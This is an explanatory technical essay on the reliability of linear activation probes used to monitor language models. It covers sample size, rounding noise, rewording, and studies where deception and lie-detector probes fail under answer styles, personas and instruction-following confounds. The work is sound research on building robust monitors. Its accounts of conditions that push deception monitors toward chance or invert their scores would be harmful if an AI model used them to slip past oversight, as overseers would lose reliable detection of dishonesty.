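Coefficients are likely to be least stable when the behaviour is rare, because a handful of examples then represent a whole class. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether plenty of negative examples can make up for having few positive ones. They trained several types of probe to detect spam in Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B, and compared using as many negatives as positives with using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

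| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC from extra negatives | Gain in recall from extra negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

Recall here is the share of positive examples that the probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negative ones. The figures are averages over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC, some of which may not be linear, so they may not hold for a typical logistic probe. The advantage also didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages, where probes trained on one to ten spam emails gained 0.012 in AUROC from the extra negatives but lost 0.031 in recall.

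Extra negatives help most when positives are scarce. If both classes have the same covariance, the sampling variance of the difference of means is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With three of each, this sum is 0.67. Increasing the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.33, almost the minimum possible with three positives. With 100 of each, the sum is 0.02, and increasing the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.011. The proportional reduction is similar, but the absolute reduction is much smaller.

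The remaining error comes from the positives, and a single one can have a very large influence. Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the loss so that both classes counted equally. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts about 583 times as much as a negative, and removing one takes away a third of the evidence about the positive class.

They also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam emails based on the real ones. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number of positives by a factor of 10 or 20 made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, so they added less information than the same number of distinct emails would have, and the probes may have learned GPT-4o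 mini's style.

"Reliable" in the paper's title refers to AUROC and recall, averaged over several random selections of examples. Neither measure shows whether different selections gave similar coefficients, and with only three positive examples the coefficients could easily differ a lot. An analyst can check this by refitting the probe three times, leaving out a different positive example each time.

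## Small input changes when the classifier stays fixed

Once a probe is in use, its coefficients usually stay fixed and only its inputs change. A user may reword a request, or the server may round numbers differently. The formula for the resulting change in the score is simpler than the one for a refit, and it needs no Hessian.

### The change in the score

If a prompt's activation moves from x to x + δ, its score changes by

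Δs = βᵀδ.

Changing the activation by δ changes the score s by exactly βᵀδ, however large δ is, because the score is linear in the activation. The probability p changes by only approximately p(1 − p)βᵀδ, because the logistic function is curved. The predicted class changes only if s and s + βᵀδ lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

In the earlier example, x = (0.8, −1.5, 2.0), β = (0.5, 0.4, 0.9) and the score is 0.9. If a rewording moves the activation by δ = (−0.1, 0.2, −0.3), the score changes by −0.05 + 0.08 − 0.27 = −0.24, to 0.66. The approximation gives a new refusal probability of 0.662, and the exact value is 0.659. The probe still predicts refusal at a threshold of one half, because the score would have to fall by more than 0.9 to flip the prediction. The shortest change in the activation that lowers the score by 0.9 is in the direction of −β and has a length of about 0.81.

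If the training data change too, a refit shifts the coefficients by Δβ. With the constant b unchanged, the total change in the score is

Δs = βᵀδ + xᵀΔβ + δᵀΔβ.

Suppose the refit lowers the third coefficient from 0.9 to 0.7, as in the earlier example. The input change contributes −0.24, the refit −0.40 and the product of the two changes +0.06, so the score falls by 0.58. The product is negligible when both changes are small but can matter when they are larger. If a new version of the language model doubled every activation, an unpenalised refit would halve β. The three terms would then be βᵀx, −βᵀx/2 and −βᵀx/2, which sum to zero, so no score would change.

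We can't tell from the formula whether a flipped verdict is a mistake, because changing the input may also change the model's answer. If the model complied with the original request but refuses the reworded one, a refusal probe's verdict should flip. If the label is a fact that the change preserves, such as whether a message is spam, a flip means that exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong.

### Rounding errors

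Some of the smallest input changes come from the hardware. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. On a graphics processor, the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of prompts the system processes at once.

Khatri measured the effect on 768 probes, a third of them logistic regressions and the rest small neural networks. The probes used activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B to predict whether a film review was positive or a text message was spam. Khatri applied each probe to the same inputs at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in the number formats float32, float16 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 rounds more coarsely than float16, though both use 16 bits.

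In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved the activation at the last prompt token by a median of 1.0% to 1.3% of its length in the two larger models and 0.5% in Gemma. The movement was about eight times smaller in float16, as expected from its three extra bits of precision.

Khatri then took final-layer probes trained on float32 activations and compared their verdicts between pairs of runs. At the last prompt token, where both runs had processed identical text, only 0.076% of verdicts differed. None of 201,960 verdicts differed when the model ran in float32 and only the batch size changed.

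A rough calculation shows why these rates are low. The share of verdicts that flip is about the average size of the score change multiplied by the density of scores at the threshold. If scores follow a normal distribution centred on the threshold, and rounding moves them by an average of 1% of their standard deviation, about 0.4% of verdicts flip. The rate is lower when a probe separates the classes well, because fewer scores lie near the threshold. Khatri found a rate of 0.14% for batch-size changes in bfloat16.

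Rounding has a larger effect once the model starts generating text. Even if the model always picks its most probable next token, a tiny rounding error can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs. By the twentieth token, the two runs had different tokens for 25% of inputs.

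| Position of the activation | Verdicts flipped, all inputs | Same tokens in both runs | Different tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

These figures pool all the formats and batch sizes. "Same tokens" means the runs agreed at all four positions in the table. At the twentieth token, inputs whose tokens differed between runs made up about a fifth of the comparisons but about 96% of the flips. For these inputs, δ is the difference between the activations of two different texts, which is much larger than a rounding error. The probes were about as accurate on these inputs as on the others, so the new text wasn't harder to classify.

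An operator can avoid some of this variation by running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings and applying the probe to those activations. The same text then always gets the same result, although the model may still write different texts under different settings.

Most of the flips don't affect accuracy because they go in both directions and cancel out. If 15 of 1,000 verdicts change from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, 2.8% of the verdicts have changed but accuracy has fallen by only 0.2 points. In Khatri's data, 6,671 verdicts at the twentieth token changed from the negative to the positive class and 6,813 changed the other way, while AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points. A monitor could therefore start sending different answers to its human reviewers with little change in either measure.

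The low rate for identical text may not hold for every monitor, because both tasks were fairly easy and commercial servers often use larger batches. A monitor for a subtler behaviour could have many more scores near its threshold. In float16, a probe could not compute a valid score for Gemma at all, because the model's activations exceeded the largest number that the format can represent.

### Same meaning, distant activations

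Changing the wording can move an activation much further than rounding does. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) used a Taylor expansion to study why language models respond differently to prompts with the same meaning. They treated the rest of the model as a function that takes the activation at one layer and gives the log-probability of a particular next token. If two prompts have activations x and x + δ, that log-probability differs by approximately gᵀδ, where g is its gradient at x. This product can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

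|gᵀδ| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖δ‖.

Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, putting the same questions into 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two versions of a question grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The gradient shrank, but its length multiplied by the distance still rose. They contrast this with an image classifier that moved images of the same class closer together over much of its depth.

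The contrast is less clear than it looks. The image classifier's activations were rescaled to the same length, but raw distances were used for the language models. Each module adds to the residual stream, so activations usually get longer in later layers, and the distances between them tend to grow. Some of the templates also call for different continuations. A letter is a likely continuation of one that ends in "Answer:", but may not be for one that ends with the last option. Training a model to predict the next token therefore encourages it to represent these templates differently.

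Liu and Chu also compared kinds of edit. In most of their tests, typing errors in up to three words moved the activation further than formatting errors such as extra spaces, and replacing up to three words with synonyms moved it least. They point out that a typing error changes how the tokenizer splits a word. Changing one letter can therefore replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones, and every later layer processes different vectors, so δ may be large even though the edit is small.

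For a linear probe, the corresponding inequality is

|βᵀδ| ≤ ‖β‖ ‖δ‖.

This limit involves no approximation, but it is usually very loose. With 4,096 coordinates, a δ in a random direction typically changes the score by about 1/64 of the limit. A long δ can therefore change the score a lot, but its length alone doesn't make that likely.

Liu and Chu tried to confirm that distance causes the sensitivity by copying one prompt's activation into the run for another. In Qwen1.5-4B, doing this three quarters of the way through the model reduced the average difference in log-probability from 2.49 to 0.73. But copying removes every difference in activation, including differences in direction, so the result doesn't show that distance itself causes the sensitivity.

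An analyst can reword a sample of prompts and calculate the score change, βᵀδ, for each, instead of relying on the limit. If these changes are roughly normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the verdict changes in about 4% of rewordings for a prompt with a score of 0.9 and about 34% for a prompt with a score of 0.2.

### Fitting new probes to altered text

A fixed probe can fail on altered text because its coefficients miss information that is still in the activations, or because the activations no longer contain that information in a linear form. Fitting a new probe to the altered text can distinguish these cases if there are enough examples. If the new probe works, the activations still contain the information and the old coefficients missed it.

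Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the text of statements instead of relabelling them, as Dies and colleagues did in their P-StaT experiments. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, negated statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged the words, as in "Much to learn, you still have". For each altered version, they trained new probes to separate true statements from false ones and tested them on text altered in the same way. They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

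Probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple, unaltered statements. As perplexity rose, AUROC fell for linear probes, non-linear probes, and a method that used no activations and only asked the model whether each statement was true. On a harder set of exam questions, the decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

Haller and colleagues refitted the probes each time, so outdated coefficients can't explain this decline. They conclude that a model's representation of truth depends on superficial resemblance to its training data. That is probably part of the explanation, but some edits also remove information. A typo in a city's name may leave even a person unsure which city is meant. Messier text may also require more training examples for an equally good probe. This could partly explain why the largest model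 they tested, with 70 billion parameters, had the steepest decline, since its activations have more coordinates to fit.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain everything either, since translation lowered AUROC sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Negation had almost no effect on a non-linear probe trained on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann, in work that Haller and colleagues discuss, had found that similar probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Together, these two results suggest that the activations still separate true from false negated statements, and that the earlier failure was due to the fixed probe.

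### Deception probes and writing styles

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested fixed probes on changes in answer style. Kumar instructed four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Logistic probes on the last token of the answer separated the two conditions almost perfectly, much like the deception probes in earlier work. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a poet or a robot, and applied the same probes. The average AUROC across the eight styles was 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for the 4B, 0.61 for the 12B and 0.49 for the 27B.

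To fix the problem, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data. On the other four styles, the retrained probes had an average AUROC of 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the larger model's failure came from narrow training data.

However, the 27B probe had also moved from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without any styled answers already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Retraining with styled answers thus added only about 0.06 of the apparent rise from 0.49 to 0.98. The 0.921 score was also about the same as the 4B probe's 0.916, so the 27B probe's earlier low score seems to have depended mostly on the layer. Layers that look equally good on data like the training set may therefore differ a lot on new text.

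The first set of results also needs some caution because, for the 4B model, the probe trained without styled answers had an AUROC of 0.542 on robotic answers in one experiment and 0.993 in the other.

The score formula suggests why retraining with several styles can help with new ones. Suppose that styles move an activation by a random δ with a mean of zero and a covariance matrix Σ_δ. If ℓ(s) is the loss on the original example, the average loss over its styled versions is approximately

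ℓ(s) + ½ p(1 − p) βᵀΣ_δβ.

The second term works like a penalty on β, but only in the directions in which style moves the activations, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty shrinks the coefficients in all directions. The retrained probe should therefore be less sensitive to an unseen style if that style moves the activations in directions similar to those in which the training styles move them.

The retrained probes succeeded, so the activations still separated the two conditions when the style changed, but this doesn't show that the probes detected lying. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to deceive. The original probes detected these examples and the false answers equally well, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. They seem to have detected the instruction, and the retrained probes may simply detect it more reliably.

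AUROC within one style also stays the same when every answer's score shifts by the same amount. If answering like a pirate raised every score by 2, a monitor with a fixed threshold would flag many more honest answers, but the AUROC would not change.

### Lie detectors and role-play

A persona can change both the activation and the model's answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from an ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The personas contradicted basic facts that the assistant stated correctly. The researchers counted these contradictions as lies, even though the answers fitted the role.

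Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing types of linear probe. Most did well when each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, but a probe could then succeed just by detecting the persona prompt. To prevent this, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt.

They also tested whether the probes confused truth with following instructions. In this test, the system prompt required a particular kind of bracket around the answer. The correct answer used the wrong bracket and the incorrect answer used the right one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs of three existing probes and one new probe were:

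| Training data for the probe | Original system prompts | Same persona prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's replies when asked "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus forced answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

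A simple model shows how an AUROC can fall well below 0.5, so that false answers usually score as more truthful than correct ones. Suppose the activation is tu + kv, where u and v are perpendicular vectors with lengths 1 and 2, t is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a false one, and k is 1 if the answer follows the instructions and −1 if it doesn't. If every correct answer in the training set follows the instructions and every false one breaks them, the fitted β is proportional to u + v, so the score is proportional to t + 4k. If the correct answers instead break the instructions and the false ones follow them, k equals −t and the score is proportional to −3t, so every false answer scores higher than every correct one.

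The forced answers in the new probe's training data break this link. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies, labelled by whether they are correct. In the simple model, adding an equal number of examples with k = −t turns β towards u, and the score then depends only on t.

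The new probe's success shows that Llama's activations still contained linear information about truth during role-play, so the other probes failed because of how their developers had built them, and their training data were only part of the problem. Under the shared persona prompt, an older truth probe had an AUROC of 0.607 when it used the last token of the statement. The AUROC rose to 0.898 when von Klinski and colleagues used the token that marks the end of the answer. Adding the chat format left it at 0.885, and adding the forced answers then raised it to about 0.976. The perfect score on the bracket test is less impressive, since the researchers designed the training data to remove exactly this confusion.

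Placing an answer after a prompt that didn't produce it might disturb a probe. As a check, both answers were also placed after the ordinary assistant prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then had an AUROC of 0.991, so unfamiliar combinations of prompt and answer can't explain its 0.328 under the persona prompt. However, this probe uses activations from the model's reply to a further question. The persona may change that reply too, so the coefficients may not be the only problem.

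The results for Gemma 4 31B suggest other sources of confusion. On that model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on the bracket test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompts. The new probe averaged at least 0.900 for every model and both kinds of prompt, but it did worse in some cases, such as an AUROC of 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 27B under the shared prompt. The model may represent facts about that fictional world much as it represents real ones, or the probe's coefficients may work poorly for this persona. Fitting a new probe to the wizard's answers would help show which explanation is right.
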